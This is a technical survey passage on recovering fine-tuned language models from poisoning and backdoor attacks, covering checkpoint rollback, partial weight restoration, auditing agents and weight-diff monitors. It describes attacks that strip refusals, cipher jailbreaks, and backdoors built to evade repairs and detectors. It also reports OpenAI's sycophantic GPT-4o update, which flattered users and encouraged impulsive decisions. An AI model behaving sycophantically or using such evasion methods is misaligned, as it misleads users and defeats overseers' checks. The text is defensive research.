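*FedRecover*, a 2023 paper by Cao, Jia and colleagues, reduces the participants' work by estimating most of their new updates. During training, the server stores every shared model and every participant's update. After identifying the attackers, it returns to the initial model and replays the run without them. The replay soon produces a different model from the original run, so the stored updates no longer fit exactly. The server corrects them with

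estimated gradient = stored gradient + H (recovered model − stored model)

where H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with one weight, suppose the stored gradient was 3 at a weight of 1.0, H is 2 and the recovered weight is 0.6. The estimate is 3 + 2 × (−0.4) = 2.2.

The server can't calculate H exactly because a language model has too many weights, so it approximates H's effect from earlier changes in the models and gradients. Approximation errors build up, so honest participants have to compute real updates in the first few rounds, at regular intervals and at the end. If a 100-round run needs real updates in the first ten rounds, the last ten and one in every ten between them, participants train in 28 rounds instead of 100.

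*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen et al., 2024) proposes Crab, which stores less than the full training history and usually doesn't go back to the beginning. It selects the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, from each, keeps the updates of the 70% of participants whose updates point most nearly in the same direction as the combined update, which leaves 42% of the full history. For ten participants, 100 rounds and a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, storage for the updates falls from 14 TB to about 5.9 TB. With a LoRA adapter of 3.4 million weights, it falls from 6.8 GB to 2.9 GB.

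Once a detector has identified the attackers, Crab calculates how much they affected each stored model. For stored round i, let A_i be the average update, H_i the average without the attackers, and G_{i−1} the combined update from the previous stored round. The sensitivity of the model from round j is

S_j = Σ ‖A_i − H_i‖

where the sum covers the stored rounds up to j. The server restores the most recent model for which

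S_j ≤ β Σ ‖H_i − G_{i−1}‖

with β = 0.3 in the main tests. (The paper omits the length signs on the right, but the comparison needs a single number on each side.) The honest participants then train from that model. For each stored round that follows, the server takes the direction of a participant's new update and gives it the length of their old one. If the new update is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the stored one had length 2, the server uses (1.2, 1.6).

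The choice of which updates to store can undermine the sensitivity score. The server is less likely to keep an update that points in an unusual direction, as an attacker's may, and discarded updates add nothing to the score. Jiang and colleagues take a score of zero to mean that the attackers had a negligible effect, but it could also mean that the server discarded the attackers' updates.

The score also depends on a correct list of attackers. If the detector misses an attacker, the server treats their updates as honest and lets that attacker take part in the recovery.

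### How well Crab works

The tests used image classifiers, 20 participants and 40 rounds. When half of the participants planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, the poisoned model's accuracy was 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining from scratch. The recovered model assigned the attackers' chosen class to about 10% of images containing the trigger. Since about 10% of the images did belong to that class, the backdoor had almost disappeared.

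The server usually restored a model from rounds 5 to 7 when few participants were malicious and from rounds 2 to 3 when half were. With 24 of the 40 rounds stored, recovery would take roughly 20 rounds instead of 40. On CIFAR-10, each recovery round took 11.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 for retraining, so the total time would fall by about half. FedRecover took 15.1 seconds per round, but its main purpose is to save participants' work. This comparison also comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

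Jiang and colleagues call the recovery "certified" because they derive an upper limit on the distance between Crab's model and one trained from scratch. But their proof starts both models from the same rollback checkpoint. If that checkpoint contains a backdoor, the supposedly clean model starts with it too, and the certificate would not reveal it.

The limit is also loose, because it adds the greatest distances that the two models could have moved from their shared start, and so it grows with the number of rounds. The last step of the proof wrongly replaces √a + √b with √(a + b). For distances of 3 and 4, this gives a limit of 5 when the models could be 7 apart. These problems make the certificate weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are.

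### An attack that begins at round 40

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes attacks by their earliness, which is how long ago they started, and their duration, which is how long they lasted. The paper measures both using the dates of the training data, but rounds work just as well here. Suppose an attack begins at round 40 and the server identifies the attackers at round 100. The attack's earliness is 60 rounds, whether or not it is still going on. Its duration is also 60 rounds if it is still going on, but only 10 if it stopped at round 50.

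The ideal rollback point is the model from round 39. Whether Crab finds it depends on β. Suppose the server stores every round and the honest term ‖H_i − G_{i−1}‖ is always 1. Removing the future attackers changes the average update by 0.1 per round before the attack, simply because their data differs from everyone else's, and by 0.6 per round once the attack begins. For a continuing attack, the rule gives these results:

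| β | Model restored | Attack rounds it contains | Rounds to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Round 39 | 0 | 61 |
| 0.2 | Round 48 | 9 | 52 |
| 0.3 | Round 65 | 26 | 35 |

At β = 0.3, the restored model contains 26 rounds of the attack because both sides of the rule are running totals, so a long honest history allows some later harm. A β below 0.1 would make the server roll back to the initial model.

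A short attack can avoid triggering a rollback. If it stops at round 50, the sensitivity at round 100 is 15.5, below the limit of 30 at β = 0.3. The server would therefore keep the latest model, although Jiang and colleagues note that backdoors can take hold within a few rounds and last for many more.

Examining each round separately would avoid this. In both versions of the example, the difference jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 at round 40, so the model from round 39 is the last one before the jump. Real differences would be noisier, so the server might need the running-total test suggested earlier for the probe loss. The published experiments don't settle the matter, because the attackers apparently took part from the beginning.

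### When the clean checkpoint has gone

A server can restore the model from round 39 only if it still has a copy. If it keeps the last 50 models, the oldest at round 100 is from round 51, so all of them postdate the start of the attack. The server has to keep models for longer than the time between the start of an attack and its detection, however short the attack was. For example, if the server discovers a ten-round attack 60 rounds after it began, it needs a checkpoint more than 60 rounds old.

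The server can store fewer checkpoints by spacing out the older ones. At round 100, for example, it could keep seven models that are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 rounds old. Restoring the oldest, from round 36, would lose only three clean rounds. Covering a period ten times as long takes only three or four more checkpoints if the intervals keep doubling, compared with ten times as many if they are evenly spaced.

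Checkpoints alone are enough to retrain the model in the ordinary way with the honest participants, but FedRecover and Crab need the stored updates too. Both also need honest participants to return with their data intact. Some may have left the project or deleted their data during the 60 rounds before detection.

If no clean intermediate model remains, the server can either return to the original aligned model, which discards all the joint training, or restore only part of the original weights.

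### The privacy cost of keeping history

Participants choose federated learning to avoid sharing their data, but an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation addresses this by using cryptography to show the server only the combined update. Sun and colleagues explain that the server then can't inspect individual contributions. Without that access, none of the detectors described here could compare participants, and neither FedRecover nor Crab could separate an attacker's updates from the rest.

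Norm bounding could still work, because participants could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit without revealing the updates. At the time of that paper, producing such proofs efficiently was still a research problem.

A server that doesn't use secure aggregation could inspect each update and delete it after the round. Recovery requires keeping the updates for as long as an attack might go unnoticed, so a single break-in could expose every participant's history. As a compromise, the server could keep only the shared models, which reveal less about any one participant. It could then roll back to an earlier round and retrain from there, but it could no longer use old updates to work out when a newly identified attacker began the attack.

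## Restoring part of the weights from the aligned checkpoint

Restoring the whole aligned model removes the attack, but also the skill the customer paid for. Retraining on cleaned data would bring the skill back if the provider could find the harmful examples. Partial restoration avoids that search by copying only some of the aligned model's weights into the fine-tuned model, in the hope that refusals and the new skill depend on different weights.

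### Choosing the weights to copy back

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) choose which weights to restore using the model's internal response to harmful requests. They run 256 such requests through the model and record the internal state at the last token of each, in a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. The average of these states is the harmful direction. The aligned direction is the same average for harmless requests.

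In five aligned models, shifting the internal state away from the harmful direction and towards the aligned one raised the share of harmful questions answered from 0–12% to 45–82%. The directions therefore influence refusals. Fine-tuning changed the harmful direction considerably, with its cosine similarity to the original averaging 0.40 to 0.82, depending on the model.

The repair tries to bring that similarity back to 1 by minimising

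L = −cos(d, d_0)

where d_0 is the original model's harmful direction and d is the current one. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of L for every weight up to the chosen layer.
2. Select the weights that a gradient step would move towards their original values. These are the weights for which gradient × (current value − original value) is positive.
3. Among them, find the 0.2% with the largest gradients, ignoring sign, and copy back their original values.

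The default is 20 rounds, which restore at most about 4% of the weights.

Here is one round with four weights, restoring two of them:

| Weight | Original | Fine-tuned | Gradient | Gradient × change | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.5 | 0.075 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.4 | −0.024 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.40 |

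Weight 3 is excluded because its product is negative. Weights 1 and 2 have the largest gradients of the other three, so the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), where 1 means "restore". Full restoration would use (1, 1, 1, 1).

The product also estimates how much L would fall if a weight returned to its original value. By this estimate, restoring weight 4 would reduce L the most, but the method ranks weights by gradient alone and does not select it. A later round could still restore it.

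### Protecting the customer's task

Copying weights back can damage the new skill, so Yang and colleagues add a step that returns some of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values. They call this step rollback, although it works in the opposite direction from a rollback to a checkpoint.

After five rounds, the software measures performance on the customer's task. If performance has fallen by more than 5%, the software starts again and this time undoes 20% of the restorations in every round. It chooses which ones to undo with the same gradient method, but now aims to bring the aligned direction back to that of the fine-tuned model. In the example, undoing the restoration of weight 2 would return that weight to −0.35. After the first five rounds, the software also stops if performance falls by more than 5%.

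Only nine of the 125 test models needed the extra step. In eight of them, it reduced the average loss of task performance from 3.4% to 1.4%. The ninth had already improved on its task and improved further. The rate of harmful answers across all nine barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.7%.

This step needs reliable test data for the customer's task, which a provider may not have. Yang and colleagues assume that a provider has none when the customer is untrustworthy, and they repeated the nine cases without this step. But those repeats apparently still stopped at a 5% loss, which such a provider could not measure.

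### Results on 125 models

The 125 models came from five chat models, five tasks and five versions of each task's data. One version had no added harmful examples, and three had 100, 500 and 1,500 respectively. The fifth had the 392 that remained after GPT-4o filtered a set of 1,500. To measure harm, the researchers asked each model 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and had ShieldLM, a language model trained for this purpose, judge the answers.

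Restoration reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74%. The reported loss of task performance, measured relative to the fine-tuned model, was 2.93%, which matches the average over only the models that got worse. The average loss is about 1.9% when the models that improved are included. The largest improvements were in detecting toxic prompts, a task that probably benefits from alignment.

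The overall average includes models in which fine-tuning had hardly damaged the safeguards. This table covers only the versions with 1,500 harmful examples and averages the results over the five tasks. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests.

| Model | BeaverTails: original | Fine-tuned | Restored | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6% | 62.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 74.4% | 0.5% |
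| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 55.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.7% | 55.0% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 95.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.4% | 52.7% | 1.1% | 11.5% | 90.1% | 2.6% |

Restoring part of the weights removed most of the damage in every model, but the remaining rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. After restoration, the Mistral model trained to detect toxic prompts still answered 47.3% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, more than the original Mistral did.

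The method also worked after training on 100 harmful examples alone, reducing the average rate on BeaverTails from 41.8% to 0.9%. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 40.2% originally to 38.1% after the attack and 34.7% after the repair.

Some restored models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the aligned direction moving closer to the harmful one. If so, a restored model might also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the paper's tests of task performance and general ability might not reveal this.

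### Cheaper repairs

Mixing refusals into the customer's data is a simpler alternative. On the task of detecting AI-polished abstracts, with 1,500 harmful examples in the data, adding an equal number of refusals reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 56.2% to 7.3% without lowering task performance. Restoration reduced the rate to 3.1% but lowered the average task score from 96.8 to 93.1. With 500 harmful examples and refusals from a different distribution, adding refusals reduced the rate from 44.8% only to 13.4%, while restoration reduced it to 2.0%.

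Training on a few refusals may also be enough to repair a model after fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen example fully restored safety, even after fine-tuning on a large amount of harmful data.

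*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), an earlier repair, sets the weights most active on harmful examples to zero instead of restoring their old values. Across various shares of harmful data, it reduced the average rate of harmful answers only from 73.5% to 60.9%, and task accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%.

### Where the damage moves

Yang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to survive the repair. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* examines whether finding the layers where refusal fails is enough to protect a model from an attacker who knows the defence. The defender has the original and compromised weights but not the attack data.

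To find the layers, the researchers ran both versions of a model on the same text and replaced one layer's output in the compromised version with that layer's output from the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of layer 12 restored almost no refusals. Replacing the output of layer 15 made the model refuse 77% to 91% of harmful requests, even though the layers above still had their compromised weights. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' work, which repaired models without changing the last third of the layers.

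The researchers then repeated the attack with all layers up to roughly this transition point frozen at their original weights. The table shows the results with 100 harmful examples. Layers count from zero, and the ranges cover three training runs. Llama Guard judged which answers were unsafe.

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition before | Transition after | Refusals with freezing | Unsafe without freezing | Unsafe with freezing |
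|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 15 | 27–28 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–15 of 32 | 15 | 17 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 15–18 | 18 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 19 | 22–23 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 31 | 35–40 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 36–40 | 43 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

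Before the attack, these models refused at least 91% of harmful requests. The attack removed almost all refusals even when some layers were frozen, because it could still alter the others. But the answers were somewhat less harmful. About 30% of them were safe despite containing no standard refusal, often because the model commented that the request was illegal or unethical.

Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of requests, compared with 0% to 5% without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. With a mixed dataset of 100 examples, Llama refused 74% to 92% of requests when 5% of the data was harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% was. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker could defeat it by adding more.

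This experiment suggests that combining the two defences could be a mistake. With all but the last four of Llama's 32 layers frozen, the attack still reduced refusals to 0–1%, and 70% to 75% of the answers were unsafe. Yang and colleagues' method would find nothing to repair, because it would compare the original and attacked models at about layer 21, where their internal states would be identical. Measuring the harmful direction nearer the end of the network would avoid this but take longer. The experiment doesn't directly contradict Yang and colleagues' results, because it doesn't test copying weights back after an attack.

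### Removing part of the update

Partial restoration can also apply to directions instead of individual weights. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* splits each LoRA update into independent directions, ranks them by strength, and removes the strongest ones, which returns the weight matrix to its original state along those directions.

After short attacks that trained only the attention layers, removing the top two directions raised the refusal rate to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing random directions never raised it above 26%. But the repair worked less well after ordinary changes to the training. In Llama, with LoRA applied to more of the network, the repaired model's refusal rate averaged 85% after an attack lasting one pass through the data and 34% after one lasting eight. The rate stayed at zero after an attack designed with the repair in mind.

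A provider might not notice that the repair was likely to fail. The researchers built a detector that measured how evenly each update spread over its directions. At a threshold that flagged three of 75 harmless jobs, it caught only three of the 14 attacks that the repair failed to undo. All three were designed to defeat the repair. Ten of the 11 that it missed were ordinary attacks, so even an attacker who had never heard of the repair could get past both the repair and the detector.

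How much of the customer's fine-tuning is lost depends on the measure. In nine jobs with mixed data, the researchers removed just enough directions to restore refusals. The models kept an average of 98% of their improvement in predicting the reference answers, but when they wrote their own answers, they kept only 28% of their improvement in word overlap with the references. Checking prediction loss alone would therefore have missed most of the damage to the written answers.

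A third approach adds back the missing refusal behaviour. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights and reports much better safety with the specialist skills preserved. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* had less success adding such a direction to the internal states of attacked models. The best setting for Llama restored refusals to only 37%. One setting for Qwen reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. The results may differ because the first paper's models were damaged by specialist training and the second's by training on harmful answers.

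### Full or partial restoration

| | Full restoration | Partial restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Returns a model that the provider has already tested | Creates a new model that nobody has tested |
| Lost work | All training since the checkpoint | Often a few per cent of task performance, sometimes much more |
| Knowledge needed | A checkpoint from before the attack | The original weights and examples of the damaged behaviour |
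| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Removed | May survive |

For a small customer job, restoring all the weights and retraining on filtered data may be quicker than restoring only part of them. A faster version of Yang and colleagues' method took 47 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights and 230 minutes for one with 32 billion. Partial restoration makes more sense when the training took weeks or the provider can't tell which examples caused the damage.

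Restoring scattered entries of the full weight matrices loses one of LoRA's practical advantages. A provider can normally serve many customers from one copy of the base model and store only a small adapter for each. After the restoration, the change to the base model no longer fits in the adapter, and the list of restored entries could be longer than the adapter itself. Continuing training is also a problem, because no saved optimizer state matches a mixture of old and new weights.

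A more serious limitation is that the defender needs to know what the attack damaged. Yang and colleagues' method checks for changes in the model's response to harmful requests, so it could miss emergent misalignment, as refusal tests can.

L may also provide little guidance on which weights to restore when the model has a backdoor, because it may already be close to its minimum if none of the requests contains the trigger. Restoring a few per cent of the weights might disrupt the backdoor by chance, but the provider couldn't check whether it had.

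Methods for removing backdoors tend to need the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights without using the original model, but assumes the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which studies image models, trains the backdoored model further on images containing the trigger. It uses the resulting change in the weights to estimate the backdoor's contribution, then subtracts that estimate.

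Researchers are looking for ways to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers in advance. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in language models and removes one at a time to measure the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones, a provider could deliberately plant and remove one to weaken any that an attacker had added. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to identify part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. Its method failed on all eight models in which the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade it. Full restoration doesn't require finding the trigger, because a checkpoint from before the attack doesn't contain the backdoor.

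## Checking the fine-tuned model before release

A test of the finished model can trigger a rollback in place of a gradient alarm, or confirm the alarm. The provider has more evidence at this stage than during training, because it can compare the model before and after fine-tuning as well as inspect the dataset.

### An agent that audits the job

Egler and colleagues gave the dataset and both models to an auditing agent, a language model that uses software tools over many turns. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no special training. Its tools let it:

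- read training examples one at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a cheaper model, which reads 100 examples at a time
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- test either model on 330 harmful requests
- repeat that test with the requests in another form, such as a cipher or with a trigger attached
- write and run Python code.

The agent uses these in any order, typically for about 20 turns, and then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserve 9 and 10 for severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses the score at which it treats a job as an attack.

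Altering the requests matters because many attacks leave a model's ordinary behaviour looking fairly safe. In one audit, the agent read three training examples written in a cipher, worked out the code and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model could not interpret the request. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which the agent decoded.

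### Eight attacks and five harmless jobs

The team ran eight attacks from the literature through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Two trained the model to comply under a particular standing instruction, one of them by giving it an obedient identity. Two used ciphers, and another mixed ten harmful identity examples into 990 ordinary ones. Two used insecure code, in one case with a trigger. The last used number sequences written by a misaligned model. Training on these sequences can pass on the misalignment even though the numbers look harmless, which researchers call subliminal learning. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets, and it missed all ten harmful identity examples in the mixed one.

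The harmless jobs were deliberately chosen to be difficult cases. They included a dataset in Kashmiri, a dataset about proteins and disease, insecure code written for teaching, and two general instruction datasets.

With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gives 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. The team also tried a larger setup in which a second agent read ten finished audits, investigated further and gave the final score.

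| Tools | Detection rate with no false positives | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| Examples, questions and altered requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.81 |
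| Examples and questions, ten audits and a reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% | 0.84 |

The best result came from using all the tools with a threshold of 9, which flagged 90 of the 160 attack audits (56.2%) and raised one false alarm in the 100 harmless ones. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would catch only 6.2% of attacks. For rollback without human review, the smaller tool set with altered requests or the ten-audit arrangement looks like a better choice, since each caught nearly half of the attacks with no false alarms.

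The 1% figure is much less certain than it looks, because the 100 audits behind it covered only five harmless models. If the agent tends to misread one kind of dataset, 20 audits of a model trained on that dataset will mostly repeat the same mistake.

### Which attacks the agent misses

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught every type of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on subliminal learning. When it caught that attack, it was often because the prompts asked for only numbers. The agent suspected this wording was a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), tried it on the model and got harmful answers. These catches were partly luck, since nothing in the numbers themselves points to the attack.

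The two ciphers were not equally hard for the agent. One replaces each letter with another, while the other hides a message in lines of verse, so the agent has to track word order over a long text. The agent mostly missed the ten harmful examples among 990 ordinary ones until it could summarise the whole file.

The auditing agent gave some of its highest risk scores to attacks that hid insecure code behind a trigger. Egler and colleagues think this may be because Claude's training data included documents about backdoored models, in which case the agent may do worse on unfamiliar backdoors. They expect it to miss backdoors whose triggers depend on meaning instead of a fixed string. An attacker might also include examples meant to mislead the agent, although the team's own attempts to distract it failed.

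Giving the agent more tools also raised its scores for harmless jobs, sometimes with good reason. For example, the Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. But the agent also gave the protein dataset high scores because it mistook the contents for false medical information. A capable auditor can also jailbreak an ordinary model, so a harmful answer is evidence against the fine-tuning job only if the original model refuses the same prompt.

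Detection rates also depend on the agent. With only training examples and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, particularly at ciphers.

### What an audit costs

An audit with the two simplest tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten of these audits would cost about $10, or 8% of the price of the job, not counting the reviewing agent's work. The tools behind the 56.2% result cost more.

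An audit is probably more useful for checking jobs that another detector has flagged than as the only test. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, auditing every job at these rates would flag 56 attacks and about 1,000 harmless jobs. Auditing only the 2,300 jobs that a first detector flagged would flag about 45 attacks and 22 harmless jobs, if the two tests make independent mistakes.

### Auditing without the training data

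The agent did much better when it could read the dataset. An auditor without the dataset can still compare the two models' outputs, as *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does. It studies attacks that make a model insert chosen content, such as a particular place name, whenever it performs a certain task. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so the attack needs no separate trigger.

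The method first gives the original and fine-tuned models the same text for each of 141 tasks and measures how differently they predict the next token. Harmless fine-tuning changes these predictions too, so a large difference only identifies tasks to check further. For the three tasks with the largest differences, it samples answers from both models. It reports poisoning if a word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

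The paper reports few false positives on clean models, but a provider might see more. For example, a customer might have a legitimate reason to train a model to end every reply with the company's slogan, and the audit could flag that phrase. The auditor can ask the customer about a flagged phrase, which is hard to do with a gradient norm.

### Looking for new behaviour in the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights. For a weight matrix W, let ΔW be the fine-tuned version minus the original. As in the repairs that removed part of a LoRA update, they split ΔW into independent directions, ordered by strength:

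ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The vectors u_1, u_2 and so on are the directions in which fine-tuning has most altered the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the strongest ones correspond to newly learned behaviour. They take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

The monitor then runs while the model is in use. For each token, it computes the cosine similarity between the model's internal activation and each direction. It records the highest and lowest similarity to each direction during ordinary conversations. If a later conversation produces a value outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range.

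This rule's false positive rate is bounded if conversations are all drawn from the same source. The chance that the nth conversation sets a new high or low in a given direction is then about 2/n, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, it takes 256,000 conversations to guarantee a rate of at most 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if users change what they ask about, so a benign shift can cause false alarms here too.

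The paper's summary reports that the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations across nine backdoor set-ups, with false positives below 1%. But in the detailed results, it flagged at least 98.6% in six set-ups and 56.4%, 66.7% and 72.6% in the other three. The 66.7% rate was probably low because the trigger words were also common in ordinary conversations. False positive rates on ordinary conversations ranged from 0.2% to 1.04%.

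On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, the method caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of at most 2%. The direction of the change in activations was again more informative than its size, as a simpler monitor based on size caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* goes further and keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change to isolate the planted behaviour. One direction may not always be enough, since *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that removing the top two directions repaired models well after short attacks but poorly after longer ones.

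The monitor has a large gap as a pre-release check because it can't flag a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, which may not happen until the attacker has the model. A provider could try running the customer's training examples through the monitor, since some of them must contain the trigger, but the customer's legitimate new skill would presumably stand out too. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this use of the monitor because they designed the method for people without access to the training data.

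Better tests of such methods are becoming possible with AuditBench, Anthropic's set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Anthropic also trained the models to be less likely to disclose that behaviour. Because every model has a planted behaviour, the set is better suited to measuring detection rates than false positives.

### Benchmark scores as a trigger

The simplest check is to run standard benchmarks and roll back if the scores fall. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, show that this check can reveal very little. They trained an image classifier and a small Qwen language model for 10,000 steps each. For each of ten chosen examples, they manipulated the gradients during 100 of those steps to make the model give a wrong answer of their choice.

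All ten manipulations succeeded in both models. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's token accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points. Such small changes are expected because ten changed answers in a test of 10,000 can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A benchmark average can reveal broad damage, but a targeted attack may not cause any.

OVIG itself checks the training run instead of the finished model. It is for an organisation that pays an outside company to train a model and suspects that the company may cut corners or tamper with the run. The procedure is as follows:

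1. The owner publishes the data, its order, the random seeds and every other setting that determines the run.
2. The company trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals. Before it learns which intervals the checkers will inspect, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved states, so that it can't alter them later.
3. The checkers pick some intervals at random and repeat the training in each, starting from the saved state.
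4. They compute the gradient on one batch twice, with their own final weights and with the company's, and compare the two gradients weight by weight.

Even when the computation is repeated honestly, rounding makes the numbers slightly different. Su and colleagues measured these differences on ten types of processor and set the limits at three times the largest they found. They set separate limits for a series of percentiles because a large change in a few weights may barely affect a single norm. Suppose a million gradient components normally differ by 0.000001 each, so that the norm of the difference is 0.001. If one component differs by 0.0005, the norm rises by only 12%, while the largest difference becomes 500 times as big.

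Without any check, the targeted manipulation succeeded in 86% of cases on the language model. When the attacker had to stay within OVIG's limits, the manipulation never succeeded. An older check based on the distance between the final weights let every manipulation through when the saved states were 2,000 steps apart.

Those results apply only to the intervals that the checkers repeat. Repeating 5% of them added 14.3% to the computation, but an attack confined to one interval would have a 95% chance of going unchecked. OVIG relies on a deposit, which the company forfeits if the checkers catch it, to make cheating unprofitable on average. The false alarm rate depends on the data. Limits set on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset, so a check of 25 such intervals would wrongly fail about a quarter of honest runs if the errors were independent.

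OVIG would not catch a fine-tuning attack that comes in through the dataset. If the owner's data is already poisoned, an honest repeat of the training reproduces the attack, so the gradients match and the run passes.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. Although no attacker was involved, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

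According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations raised no concern before release. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decide a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions.

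The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such a test. OpenAI believes that the added signal helped to weaken the one that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback.

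A gradient alarm would probably not have helped. OpenAI describes several changes that each looked beneficial but caused harm when combined, and it does not mention any instability during training.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

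OpenAI could restore the old version because it still had that model and knew how it behaved in use. The rollback also removed the update's other intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data, because they were part of the same model.

OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release when testers' impressions are bad, even if the metrics look good. These changes should catch more faults of this kind, though they will presumably also delay some sound updates.
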